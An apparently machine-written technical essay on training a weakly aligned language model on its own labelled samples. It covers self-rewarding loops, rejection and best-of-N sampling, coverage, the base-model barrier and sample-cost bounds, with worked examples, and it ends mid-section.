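# Training a poorly aligned model on its own samples: sampling cost, distribution mismatch and degradation

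## The self-labelling loop and the distribution it aims at

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and produces an answer by drawing from those probabilities piece by piece. Training on web text alone makes a model fluent but not helpful. When asked "What is the capital of France?", for example, it may continue with more questions about capitals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the source of this example, is a textbook on the later training that corrects this problem. That training has traditionally relied on people to write good answers or compare pairs of answers. Their work is slow and expensive, so developers look for ways to have the model produce its own training data.

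In a self-labelling loop, the model answers a batch of prompts, an automatic procedure labels the answers, the model trains on a selection of them, and the updated model starts the next round. Nobody supplies new human judgements once the loop is running. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), similarly requires the loop to run without ongoing human annotation but allows it to contain outside parts such as a separate scorer or a checker.

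The first round of training depends on the starting model, which generates the first batch of samples. Here, a model is poorly aligned if it gives little probability to the answers people would prefer, whether or not it has hostile aims. Most samples from such a model are of little use, and the few good ones still do not follow the distribution that the training aims at.

### One round with one prompt

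In the procedure from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model samples four answers to a prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. If the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?", one answer might recommend cold water and detergent in a sensible order, another might say only to wash the shirt, a third might drift into the history of wine, and a fourth might list further questions about laundry.

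The same model then labels the answers. Its grading prompt contains the question, one of the answers and a scheme that awards up to five points, starting with one for relevance and ending with one for an expert, well-fitted reply. The model grades each answer three times, and the procedure averages the scores. The answer with the highest average and the one with the lowest form a preference pair, marked as chosen and rejected respectively, and the procedure discards the rest. If the averages are 4.0, 2.3, 2.0 and 0.7, for example, it pairs the answers that scored 4.0 and 0.7. If the highest and lowest averages are equal, it creates no pair for that prompt.

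Yuan and colleagues collected 3,964 such pairs in the first round, trained on them, and had the updated model produce another 6,942 for the second. The loop started with 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings, and a separate, fixed model wrote the new prompts. The procedure always takes the best of four answers, so if all four had been bad, the least bad would still have become the chosen answer.

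### Where the labels come from

The label is usually a number, the reward. Loops in the literature mostly get it from one of four sources.

A **reward model** is a separate network trained on human comparisons of answers. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where x is the prompt, r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. An answer with one more point of reward than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. People make these comparisons before the loop starts, and the reward model usually stays frozen after that.

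With the **model as judge**, as in the wine example, the same network writes and grades the samples. Yuan and colleagues argue for this on the ground that the judge can improve along with the model, unlike a frozen reward model.

A **majority vote** works for questions with a short final answer. If nine of sixteen sampled solutions to an arithmetic problem end in 42, the method treats 42 as correct and rewards those nine. It relies on wrong answers varying more than right ones. It does not work for the wine stain question, where no two answers match.

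The **model's own probabilities** can also serve as the reward. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a model that has had one round of preference training. It scores an answer by β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π is the trained model, π_ref is the same model before that training, and β is a constant. An answer scores well if the training made it more likely. A theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), studies an even simpler reward, the log-probability of the answer under the current model.

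The choice of label source matters more when the starting model is bad. A frozen reward model gives an answer the same score whichever model wrote it. The other three sources depend on the model being trained, so a bad model tends to label badly too.

### Where the method came from and who uses it

The self-labelling loop predates language models. In *Continuous Pseudo-Labeling from the Start*, Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022) trace it to Scudder in 1965 and to Lee's 2013 work on image recognition. A model trained on a small labelled set guesses labels for a large unlabelled one, and these guesses, called pseudo-labels, are then used for training as if they were true. Speech researchers first regenerated the pseudo-labels for the whole dataset between rounds of training, and later produced them continuously from a very recent version of the model.

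Berrebbi and colleagues found that without an initial phase of training on labelled speech, the first pseudo-labels had a word error rate above 90%, because the model's output was more or less random. With ten hours of labelled speech available, skipping that phase raised the final error rate from 13.8% to 23.3%. In another configuration, which replaced stored pseudo-labels less often, training without the phase diverged. Such runs can end in a model that transcribes everything as silence. The researchers did get training from scratch to work, but only after adding two stabilising techniques.

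The usual starting point for language models is *STaR*, the "Self-Taught Reasoner". Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model with six billion parameters write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, trained it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process. The resulting model scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, against 73.0% for a model thirty times larger that had been trained directly on the answers. The loop stalled on questions the model never got right, since those gave it nothing to train on. For these, they showed the model the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led there.

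*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to learned preferences instead of known answers. ReST alternates a "Grow" step, which samples many outputs, with several "Improve" steps, which train on the outputs above a rising reward threshold. On German-to-English translation, the average reward rose from 70.9 after ordinary supervised training to 77.8 after one Grow step and 83.1 after two. The method selects outputs by this same reward, so one would expect it to rise. Better evidence is that human raters also preferred ReST's translations to those of the supervised baseline. The algorithm's description specifies an initial model "of reasonable quality". *Beyond Human Data* (2023) applied a close relative of ReST to mathematics and code, where a program can often compute the reward.

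*Self-Rewarding Language Models* then removed the separate scorer. Over three successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% to 20.4%. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to address this by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

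Parts of the loop were common in commercial training in 2025 and 2026, although the leading labs do not publish full recipes. In the recipes Lambert documents, the model in training usually supplies the answers and something else supplies the labels. For example, the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, began with more than 100,000 heavily filtered samples from an earlier model and ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They then sampled and filtered about 800,000 answers from the resulting model and trained on those. A newer recipe trains several specialist models and merges them into one student model. The student writes answers and the specialists correct them token by token. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten.

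Research on the older designs continues. *ReST-RL* (2025) combines reward filtering with reinforcement learning for code, and samples new continuations from selected partial answers. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, and criticises it for often making a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy.

### The target distribution

What is all this training supposed to converge on? Most of the theory starts from one objective: get as much reward as possible without moving too far from the starting model. "Far" here means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x, with π₀ the starting model and π any other model, it is

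KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that π gives to answer y, and the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. It becomes large when π puts a lot of probability on answers that π₀ considered unlikely. The objective is then to choose the π that maximises

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

with E the average over prompts and over answers drawn from π. The positive number β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it: a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without the penalty the model may end up giving a single high-reward answer every time.

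This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here π* is the target distribution, and Z(x) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one. To prove the result, we write the KL term out inside the average and divide by −β, so the task becomes minimising the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm and dividing by Z turns this into KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z. Since log Z does not depend on π, the expression is smallest when the KL term reaches its minimum of zero, which happens when π equals π*.

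To illustrate the formula with the wine stain example, suppose the starting model has three possible answers: a list of laundry questions (probability 0.90, reward 0), a vague reply (0.09, reward 1) and a useful one (0.01, reward 3).

| Answer | Starting model | Target, β = 10 | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of questions | 90% | 89% | 67% | 16% |
| Vague reply | 9% | 10% | 18% | 12% |
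| Useful reply | 1% | 1% | 15% | 72% |

With a large β the target is nearly the starting model, and as β shrinks the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend a small β when the reward model is accurate and a larger one when it is not, though in practice they choose β by trying values on validation data.

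For a poorly aligned model, the important part of the formula is the starting model, which appears as a factor. The target is the starting model's distribution reweighted by reward, so it differs from "the answers people like best". If the useful reply's initial probability drops from 1% to 0.01% and its reward stays the same, its share of the target at β = 0.5 falls from 72% to about 2.5%. An answer that starts with zero probability has zero probability in the target, whatever its reward. A bad starting model therefore makes the target worse as well as harder to reach.

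Two variations on the loop change the target. Chen and colleagues replace π₀ in every round with the model from the previous round. With a fixed reward and perfect training, two such rounds at β = 0.5 would give the same result as a single round at β = 0.25, so the original model constrains the result less with each round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* uses log π₀(y|x) as the reward r, which makes the target proportional to π₀ raised to the power 1 + 1/β. This gives likely answers still more probability, an effect called sharpening. In the wine example with β = 1, the useful reply would drop from 1% to about 0.01%, even if the training worked as designed.

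### Two ways of training towards it

Nobody can compute π* directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Self-labelling loops instead approximate π* from samples, usually with one of two updates.

Supervised training on selected answers is the simpler method. The developer draws N answers per prompt, keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-N) or all those above a threshold, and trains the model to make the kept answers more likely. Lambert reports that successful versions draw 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. In his worked example, with five prompts and four answers each, taking the best answer per prompt keeps one from every prompt, while taking the five best answers overall keeps two from one prompt and none from the prompt whose best answer scored lowest. Selecting the best answers overall tends to drop the prompts on which a model most needs to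 improve.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses preference pairs instead. It turns the target formula around, so that the reward is expressed through the two models:

r(x,y) = β · log [ π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from probabilities alone:

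L = −E log σ( β · log [ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β · log [ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the fixed reference (in the first round, the starting model), y_w is the chosen answer, y_l is the rejected answer, and E is the average over the stored pairs. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the reference, by more than it raises that of the rejected answer. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly get the largest weight in the update. DPO needs no separate reward model during training, but someone or something still has to decide which answer in each pair is better.

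### Three gaps

The phrase "distribution mismatch" covers at least three different problems in this literature, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

In the wine example at β = 0.5, the target gives the useful reply 72% of the time and the starting model gives it 1% of the time, so training data drawn from the starting model match the target poorly. Liu and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that the best data for estimating the target policy π* in DPO would be pairs drawn from π* itself. Pairs from the starting model don't meet this condition, even if people label them. Liu and colleagues propose rejecting some of the samples so that the rest follow the target distribution. The share kept, called the acceptance rate, depends on coverage, which is how much probability the sampling model gives to the answers the target favours.

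The reward model in the same study agreed with held-out human preferences 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for assistant dialogue. Perfect agreement was not possible, because people also disagree with one another. Even perfect thinning of the samples would therefore produce the target for that reward model, which is only an estimate of the target for people. Drawing more samples would not close this gap. When the model labels its own answers, its labelling errors may also be correlated with the errors in the answers.

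Training changes the model but not the stored dataset. Answers from the current model are on-policy data, and answers from any other source, including earlier versions of the model, are off-policy. ReST deliberately reuses each batch for several Improve steps because sampling takes a lot of compute, so some of its training is off-policy. DPO on a public dataset is off-policy from the first step because other models wrote the answers. If the model that produced the dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model on the chosen answers, which brings it closer to the model that wrote them.

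Researchers still disagree about how much the age and origin of the data matter. According to Lambert, work around Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, indicated that some of the answers should come from the model being trained. In 2025, the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams instead paired chosen answers from a large Qwen 3 model with rejected answers from a very small one, on the theory that the contrast between the two answers matters more than which model wrote them.

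Narrowing one gap can also widen another. Chen and colleagues therefore mix human preference data into every round of their loop. The human data have better labels but are off-policy, while the model's fresh answers are closer to on-policy but have noisier labels. Fresh sampling solves only the problem of stale data. If the poorly aligned model answers the wine question a hundred times, all the answers are on-policy, but about ninety of them are lists of questions about laundry.

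## How many samples a poorly aligned model needs

If ninety of a hundred answers are lists of laundry questions, a developer can draw more answers. The number needed depends on how far the starting model is from the target, and it is easy to calculate using rejection sampling, the statistical method behind the thinning described above.

### Rejection sampling step by step

In the version that Liu and colleagues use, the proposals come from the starting model π₀ and the surviving answers should follow the target π*. For a single prompt x, the procedure is:

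1. Draw an answer y from π₀ and compute its reward r(x,y).
2. Compute exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward that any answer to this prompt can get. The result lies between 0 and 1.
3. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1. Keep the answer if u is below the result of step 2, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until there are enough answers.

An answer with the top reward is always kept. One with a reward β lower is kept 37% of the time, and one with a reward 5β lower is kept 0.7% of the time.

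The survivors follow the target because the procedure is a case of rejection sampling, which keeps y with probability π*(y|x) / (M·π₀(y|x)). Here M is the largest value of π*/π₀ over all answers, so the probability never exceeds one. The target formula gives π*/π₀ = exp(r/β)/Z and therefore M = exp(r_max/β)/Z. Dividing the ratio by M gives exp((r − r_max)/β), the quantity in step 2. Z cancels, so the procedure never needs it.

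The probability of drawing a particular y and then keeping it is π₀ · π*/(M·π₀) = π*/M. Kept answers therefore turn up in proportion to π*, as they should. Adding up π*/M over all answers gives 1/M, because the probabilities in π* sum to one. This total is also the average probability of keeping a draw, so

acceptance rate = E[ exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β) ] = 1/M

with the average E over answers drawn from π₀. Liu and colleagues state this as a theorem. On average, one kept answer costs M draws.

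As β approaches zero, only answers with the top reward are accepted, and the acceptance rate becomes the probability of drawing one of them. Much of the language model literature uses "rejection sampling" to mean only this limiting case, best-of-N.

### A weak model and a better one

Suppose that answers to some prompt are good, middling or bad, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and that β is 0.1.

| Answer | Reward | Probability of keeping it | Weak model | Better model |
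|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 | 1% | 30% |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.0067 | 19% | 50% |
| Bad | 0 | 0.000045 | 80% | 20% |

For the weak model, the acceptance rate is 0.01 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.0067 + 0.80 × 0.000045, or about 1.1%. For the better model, the same calculation gives about 30%. The weak model needs 88 draws per kept answer, and the better one needs 3.3.

Most loops draw a small, fixed number of answers per prompt instead of sampling until enough pass the filter. With eight draws, the chance of getting at least one good answer is 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7% for the weak model and 1 − 0.7⁸ = 94% for the better one. On the other 92% of such prompts, the weak model produces no good answers, and best-of-eight selection usually picks a middling one. A 95% chance of at least one good answer requires 299 draws from the weak model and nine from the better one.

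Raising β means fewer draws per accepted sample, because it moves the target back towards the weak model. At β = 0.5, the weak model's acceptance rate rises to 19%, but only about 5% of the answers in the target are good, compared with 88% at β = 0.1.

In practice r_max is unknown, so Liu and colleagues replace it with the highest reward among 64 sampled candidates, of which they keep eight. After each pass through the candidates, the procedure removes the ones it kept from the pool and recalculates the highest reward among the rest. Each pass therefore keeps at least one answer, and the procedure always returns eight. Their theorem describes the limit of infinitely many candidates, and for a weak model 64 can be far too few to approximate that limit. In the example, 64 draws contain 0.64 good answers on average and none 53% of the time. The eight answers kept would mostly be middling, although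 the target is 88% good. Getting eight answers that follow the target would take about 700 draws.

The developer could not detect this shortfall from the output. If a batch has no good answers, the middling ones have the highest observed reward and are always accepted, so the measured acceptance rate is a healthy-looking 20% or so instead of 1.1%.

This problem was less severe for Liu and colleagues because their starting model already had supervised training on summaries or dialogue. Sampling and ranking took less than 10% of their total training time. On Reddit summaries, training on pairs from eight unfiltered samples gave a win rate of 68.5% against the reference summaries, as judged by a larger language model. Using all 64 samples raised this only to 68.8%, while rejection sampling from 64 down to eight raised it to 71.9%. A knockout tournament among all 64 did nearly as well, at 71.1%.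 So with a reasonably good starting model, extra samples hardly helped unless a selection procedure used their rewards.

### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

The number M is a density ratio: it compares how much probability two distributions give to the same answer. It is also a common way to measure coverage. Writing

C = max over y of π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

a small C means that the starting model covers the target well. In the example, C is 88 for the weak model and 3.3 for the better one. The maximum is a strict measure, since one answer that the starting model almost never gives can make C large even if it is also uncommon in the target.

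A less strict measure averages the logarithm of the ratio π*/π₀ over answers from the target. This average is KL(π* ‖ π₀), the same divergence that the training objective penalises. Its exponential is about 49 for the weak model and 3.1 for the better one. The number of samples training needs is therefore closely related to how far it has to move the model.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses "coverage" to mean the probability that a pretrained model gives to high-quality responses, and argues that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for later training and best-of-N sampling to succeed. Next-token cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of pretraining, can be a poor predictor of that success. A developer who picks a starting model by its loss may therefore pick one that needs many more samples than another model would.

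### Why long answers can cost exponentially more

A model writes an answer token by token, so the probability of a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of ten tokens has a probability of 35% and one of a hundred tokens has a probability of 0.003%. A good answer can usually be worded in many ways, so the probability of sampling any one of them is higher than that of a particular wording. But if the answer depends on a long series of steps that all have to be right, even a small chance of error at each step can make a good answer unlikely.

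One might hope to avoid the cost by not throwing anything away. Importance sampling keeps every draw and gives it the weight π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x), so that answers the starting model produces too rarely count for more. To estimate the average of some quantity f under the target, it takes n draws from π₀ and computes

(1/n) · Σ f(yᵢ) · π*(yᵢ|x) / π₀(yᵢ|x)

This estimate is right on average for any n. However, *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that about exp(KL(π* ‖ π₀)) samples are necessary and sufficient for a single batch to be reliable.

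More precisely, let L be the KL divergence. With exp(L + t) samples, the expected error is at most the typical size of f under the target multiplied by

e^(−t/4) + 2·√P( log(π*/π₀) > L + t/2 )

where P is the probability under the target. With only exp(L − t) samples, the method fails even for the constant f = 1, whose true average is one. The probability that the estimate reaches 1 − δ is then at most

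e^(−t/2) + P( log(π*/π₀) ≤ L − t/2 ) / (1 − δ)

Both bounds are useful when the log-ratio stays close to its average, which is often true in large systems. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the exp(KL) rule is shorthand for these more careful statements, and gives a simple necessary and sufficient condition to close a gap in the approach.

For a self-labelling loop, the constant function corresponds to estimating Z. With too few samples, the estimate is usually too low because the batch is missing the answers with the largest weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging reliability by the variance within the sample, since a batch that has missed all the good answers can still have low variance.

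Their example with binomial distributions shows that a moderate difference in quality per step can greatly change the number of samples needed for a long answer. Suppose an answer consists of N independent steps, and each step goes well 90% of the time under the target and 50% under the starting model. The divergence is then 0.37 per step, or 0.37N for the whole answer. The required number of samples is about 40 for ten steps, 1,600 for twenty and 98 million for fifty. If the starting model gets each step right 80% of the time instead, fifty steps need only about six samples.

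This exponential growth has a limit if both β and the range of rewards are fixed. The ratio π*/π₀ can't exceed exp((r_max − r_min)/β), where r_min is the lowest reward, so in the three-answer example no starting model could need more than about 22,000 draws per kept answer. But near that limit the target distribution contains hardly any good answers, so hardly any of the answers that rejection sampling keeps are good. If the developer needs a good answer, the number of draws required grows exponentially again.

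### The base-model barrier

So far the model has stayed fixed during sampling. Training changes the model, and one that improves after its first few successes might need far fewer samples in total. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) worked out when this helps in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*.

The analysis uses a simplified language model in which training changes only the last layer of the network. An answer has N tokens, each chosen from k possibilities, and each prompt has exactly one correct answer. The analysis also assumes that some setting of the weights scores the correct next token at least γ higher than any other at every position, provided the earlier tokens are correct. This γ is called the margin. The reward is 1 for the complete correct answer and 0 otherwise.

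The training method is a basic policy gradient. It draws an answer and, if the reward is 1, adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. If the reward is 0, nothing changes. Let α be the probability that the sampling model gives to the correct answer. On prompts with at least this likelihood, the method reaches an error of ε with a number of reward checks of order

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

up to logarithmic factors, if it may try several answers per prompt. The term 1/α has a simple origin. It takes about 1/α draws to see one correct answer, and only correct answers teach the model anything. At α = 30%, that is three or four draws per success, and at α = 1% it is a hundred. As long as α isn't exponentially small in the length of the answer, the total remains manageable.

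Overall accuracy depends on the worst-covered prompts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu measure coverage with the likelihood quantile Q(ε), the likelihood of a correct answer that the model exceeds on all but a fraction ε of prompts. To bring the overall error below ε, the number of checks has to grow like 1/Q(ε). Suppose the base model does tolerably on 95% of prompts and no better than random guessing on the other 5%. Training can fix most of the 95% with relatively few checks, but getting the overall error well below 5% may require a blind search of up to kᴺ attempts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier.

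The paper proves that, in suitable worst cases, no learner restricted to rewards for complete answers can do substantially better, so the barrier doesn't come from a poor choice of algorithm. It also proves that no pretraining method can guarantee a better likelihood quantile in general unless it has roughly as many labelled examples as it would need to reach the desired error by itself.

Rewards for single steps lower the bound because they let the learner search for one token at a time. Suppose a checker can confirm after each token that the answer is correct so far. The learner can then try tokens at each position until one passes before moving to the next. Each position takes at most about k attempts, so the whole answer takes about N·k instead of kᴺ. With ten possible tokens and twenty positions, this is about 200 attempts instead of 10²⁰. The base model also only has to give reasonable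 probability to the next correct token after a correct beginning, even if it would almost never complete the answer alone.

A synthetic experiment in the paper fits the theory. The answers had 128 tokens, and the prompts came from 32 clusters. After pretraining, the likelihood of the correct answer was below 10⁻¹² for four of the clusters. Another 4,000 training steps with rewards for complete answers left all four near zero, while rewards for single tokens raised their average likelihood. The paper also compares Qwen3-8B with its base version on 500 mathematics problems, drawing 64 answers to each. The trained model did better across most of the range of difficulty, but both models had an estimated likelihood of zero on the hardest problems. This is weaker evidence for a barrier, because a model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 64 draws more than half the time.

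*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how the starting probability of a rewarded output affects learning. Models were rewarded for producing one exact line from a film, after some copies had been fine-tuned to make the line more likely and others to make it less likely. With an all-or-nothing reward, the copies more likely to produce the line learned it quickly, and the less likely ones never did. Among unmodified models, Qwen2-7B started at about 3.5% and learned the line after 40 steps without progress, while Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. These two models also differ in size and generation, so the fine-tuned copies are better evidence for the effect of starting probability. The smaller model might have learned the line with a longer run or larger batches, since a probability of 0.5% means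 one success in 200 draws on average.

Clay and colleagues then gave partial credit based on how many edits separated the output from the line. Training with this reward could teach behaviour that had almost no probability at the start. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found a more limited benefit on programming tasks where no sampled program passed all the tests. Credit for each passed test gave the model something to learn from, but progress stalled after about 100 steps with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. Per-test credit worked better as a warm-up before switching to a reward given only for passing every test.

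Partial credit can therefore help get past the barrier only if it rewards partial answers that lead to good ones. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume a perfectly accurate checker and leave open how to learn one. Mathematics and code sometimes allow a nearly perfect checker, but nobody has a program that can confirm, after five words, that an answer to the wine stain question is going well.

### Prompts without a single good sample

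A prompt with no good samples teaches the model almost nothing within a single update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, draws a group of answers to each prompt and updates the model using the difference between each answer's reward and the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, all the differences are zero.

The model may still learn to answer such a prompt, because it also trains on other prompts. A model that fails every attempt at one integral may learn integration by parts from easier ones and then solve it. The worst-case results above don't rule this out. A lower bound that holds for some distribution of prompts still allows for others that need fewer samples, and the synthetic experiment offered little opportunity for transfer. Its clusters were nearly at right angles to one another, so the model could learn little from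 one cluster that applied to another, beyond how each token depends on the one before it.

In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at the moment when a model first solves a prompt. They trained a mathematics model with seven billion parameters on a fixed set of 1,024 problems and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 answers was correct. At the checkpoint they studied, an average of 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, while 116 went from solved to unsolved.

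Most of this movement could be chance. A problem with a constant success rate of 1% counts as solved in 47% of such tests, so it will often switch between solved and unsolved. If the model isn't changing, gains and losses should be equal on average, so only the excess of gains over losses is evidence of learning. Here the excess was four problems. On a separate set of hard problems that the model did not train on, 12 of 134 unsolved problems became solved and about five solved problems became unsolved. In a second run from the same checkpoint, the figures were about eight and five. This is modest evidence of transfer.

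*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Its method, OM-GRPO, trains on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. It rewards each solution according to how many others in its group reach the same final answer, and excludes the tokens of that answer from the update, so that training acts on the reasoning before it. Ye and colleagues followed 3,795 problems for which all eight initial solutions were wrong. Pass@8 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts, so it started at zero for this set. During training, cumulative Pass@8 rose to about 65%, and cumulative Avg@8, which is based on the share of the eight attempts that are correct, reached about 49%.

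Drawing more samples could produce the 65% cumulative Pass@8 figure without any learning. The standard training run has six epochs, or passes through the data, with eight solutions per problem in each. If the first eight define the group and a problem counts as solved after any later success, every problem gets another 40 chances. A frozen model with a success rate of only 2.6% on each problem would solve 1 − 0.974⁴⁰, or about 65%, of them. It would also fail all of its first eight attempts on a given problem 81% of the time, so an initial score of zero would be normal.

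*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other work on reasoning, where trained models outperform their base models when both generate a few answers, but the base models often catch up as the number of answers grows.

The Avg@8 figure is harder to explain this way. The same frozen model would get 2.6% of its attempts right. Even if "cumulative" meant taking each problem's best group of eight so far, its average would be only about 9%, far below 49%, so the model almost certainly learned to solve many of these problems more reliably.

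Transfer probably played a part, because at the start every reward for agreement on these problems went to a wrong answer, but there may have been other causes. OM-GRPO also rewards putting the final answer in a format that the grading program can read, so some of the initial failures may have been correct solutions in the wrong format. And once a correct answer turns up by luck and becomes common within its group, training can reinforce it directly. Sampling a frozen copy of the model equally often would measure the contribution of extra draws, and leaving these problems out of training would isolate transfer, but Ye and colleagues report neither comparison. On their cumulative measure, about 35% of the problems remained unsolved.

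## Why the selected samples still differ from the target

Few developers would draw 88 samples for each answer they keep, so suppose a loop trains on the best of eight instead. Suppose also that the scorer makes no mistakes, so the only problem is the weak model from the earlier example.

### What best-of-eight puts in the data

As calculated earlier, the best of the weak model's eight answers is good about 8% of the time. It is bad only if all eight are bad, which happens 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% of the time. The remaining 75% of the time, it is middling.

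| Answer | Weak model | Best of 8 | Best of 64 | Best of 214 | Target, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1% | 8% | 47% | 88% | 88% |
| Middling | 19% | 75% | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| Bad | 80% | 17% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.3% |

A model that imitated the best-of-eight data perfectly would give a good answer 8% of the time, eight times as often as before but still far below 88%.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the general rule. If no two answers have the same reward, best-of-N returns answer y with probability

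F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

where F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The gap between F and F⁻ is just π₀(y|x), and a little algebra shows that the whole expression can't exceed N·π₀(y|x). Best-of-N therefore makes an answer at most N times as likely as it was. The target makes good answers 88 times as likely, so eight draws can't be enough, however clever the scorer.

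Best-of-eight doesn't match the target for any other β either. Its ratio of middling to bad answers matches the target formula at β = 0.17, but its ratio of good to middling answers matches it at β = 0.75. The right N also depends on the prompt. The better model from the earlier example needs 13 draws to reach its own target's share of good answers, while the weak one needs 214. Using a single N for a whole dataset therefore overshoots the target on some prompts and falls well short on others.

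The KL divergence from the starting model shows the same limit. Beirami and colleagues prove that

KL(best-of-N ‖ π₀) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 8 the bound is 1.2. The target in the example has a divergence of 3.9 from the weak model, and the bound doesn't reach that until N is about 131. The first few draws improve the samples a lot, but because the bound grows with the logarithm of N, each further unit of divergence requires roughly 2.7 times as many draws. The number of draws therefore grows exponentially with the divergence, as it did for rejection sampling.

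Earlier papers often treated the bound as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues give a counterexample, a model with two equally likely outputs. Its true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the bound grows without limit as N increases. In the three-answer example, the true divergence for best-of-eight is 0.94. The bound is nearly exact when every individual answer is very unlikely and N is modest. These conditions generally hold for long free text but not for multiple choice.

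The same paper shows that best-of-N beats a fresh draw from the starting model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 89% for N = 8. In the example, the win rate is 82%, counting ties as half a win. A developer who measured only this win rate would be satisfied with the selected data, even though 92% of it is still not good.

### More draws need a better scorer

Drawing 214 answers per prompt corrects the proportions in the table only because the scorer is perfect. Suppose the scorer instead gave the top reward to 1% of bad answers. The weak model would then produce a bad answer with the top reward 0.8% of the time and a good one 1% of the time. With enough draws, about 44% of the selected answers would be bad. With the better model and the same scorer, fewer than 1% of the selected answers would be bad.

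Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version. They measure coverage as C, the average of π*/π₀ over answers from the target, and the scorer's error as ε², its mean squared error on answers from the starting model. For C of at least 16, there are cases in which every possible selection method falls short of the target's average reward by at least

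¼ · √(C · ε²)

For the weak model, C is about 78, so a typical scoring error of 0.05 can cause a loss of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Drawing more samples does not remove this loss. Best-of-N can even get worse with more draws, because they turn up more answers that the scorer overrates. Huang and colleagues observed this on grade-school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose with N and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising.

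### Where preference pairs should come from

Preference training raises a similar problem, with pairs in place of single answers. As mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues want these pairs to come from the target itself. Their reasoning starts from the formula that DPO uses, in which the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ depends only on π* and π₀:

P(y₁ preferred) = σ( β·log[π*(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β·log[π*(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)] )

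Because the distribution π* is unknown, they treat the task as estimating it from samples. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the observed data most probable. In their view, a proper maximum-likelihood estimate of π* requires labelled pairs drawn from π*.

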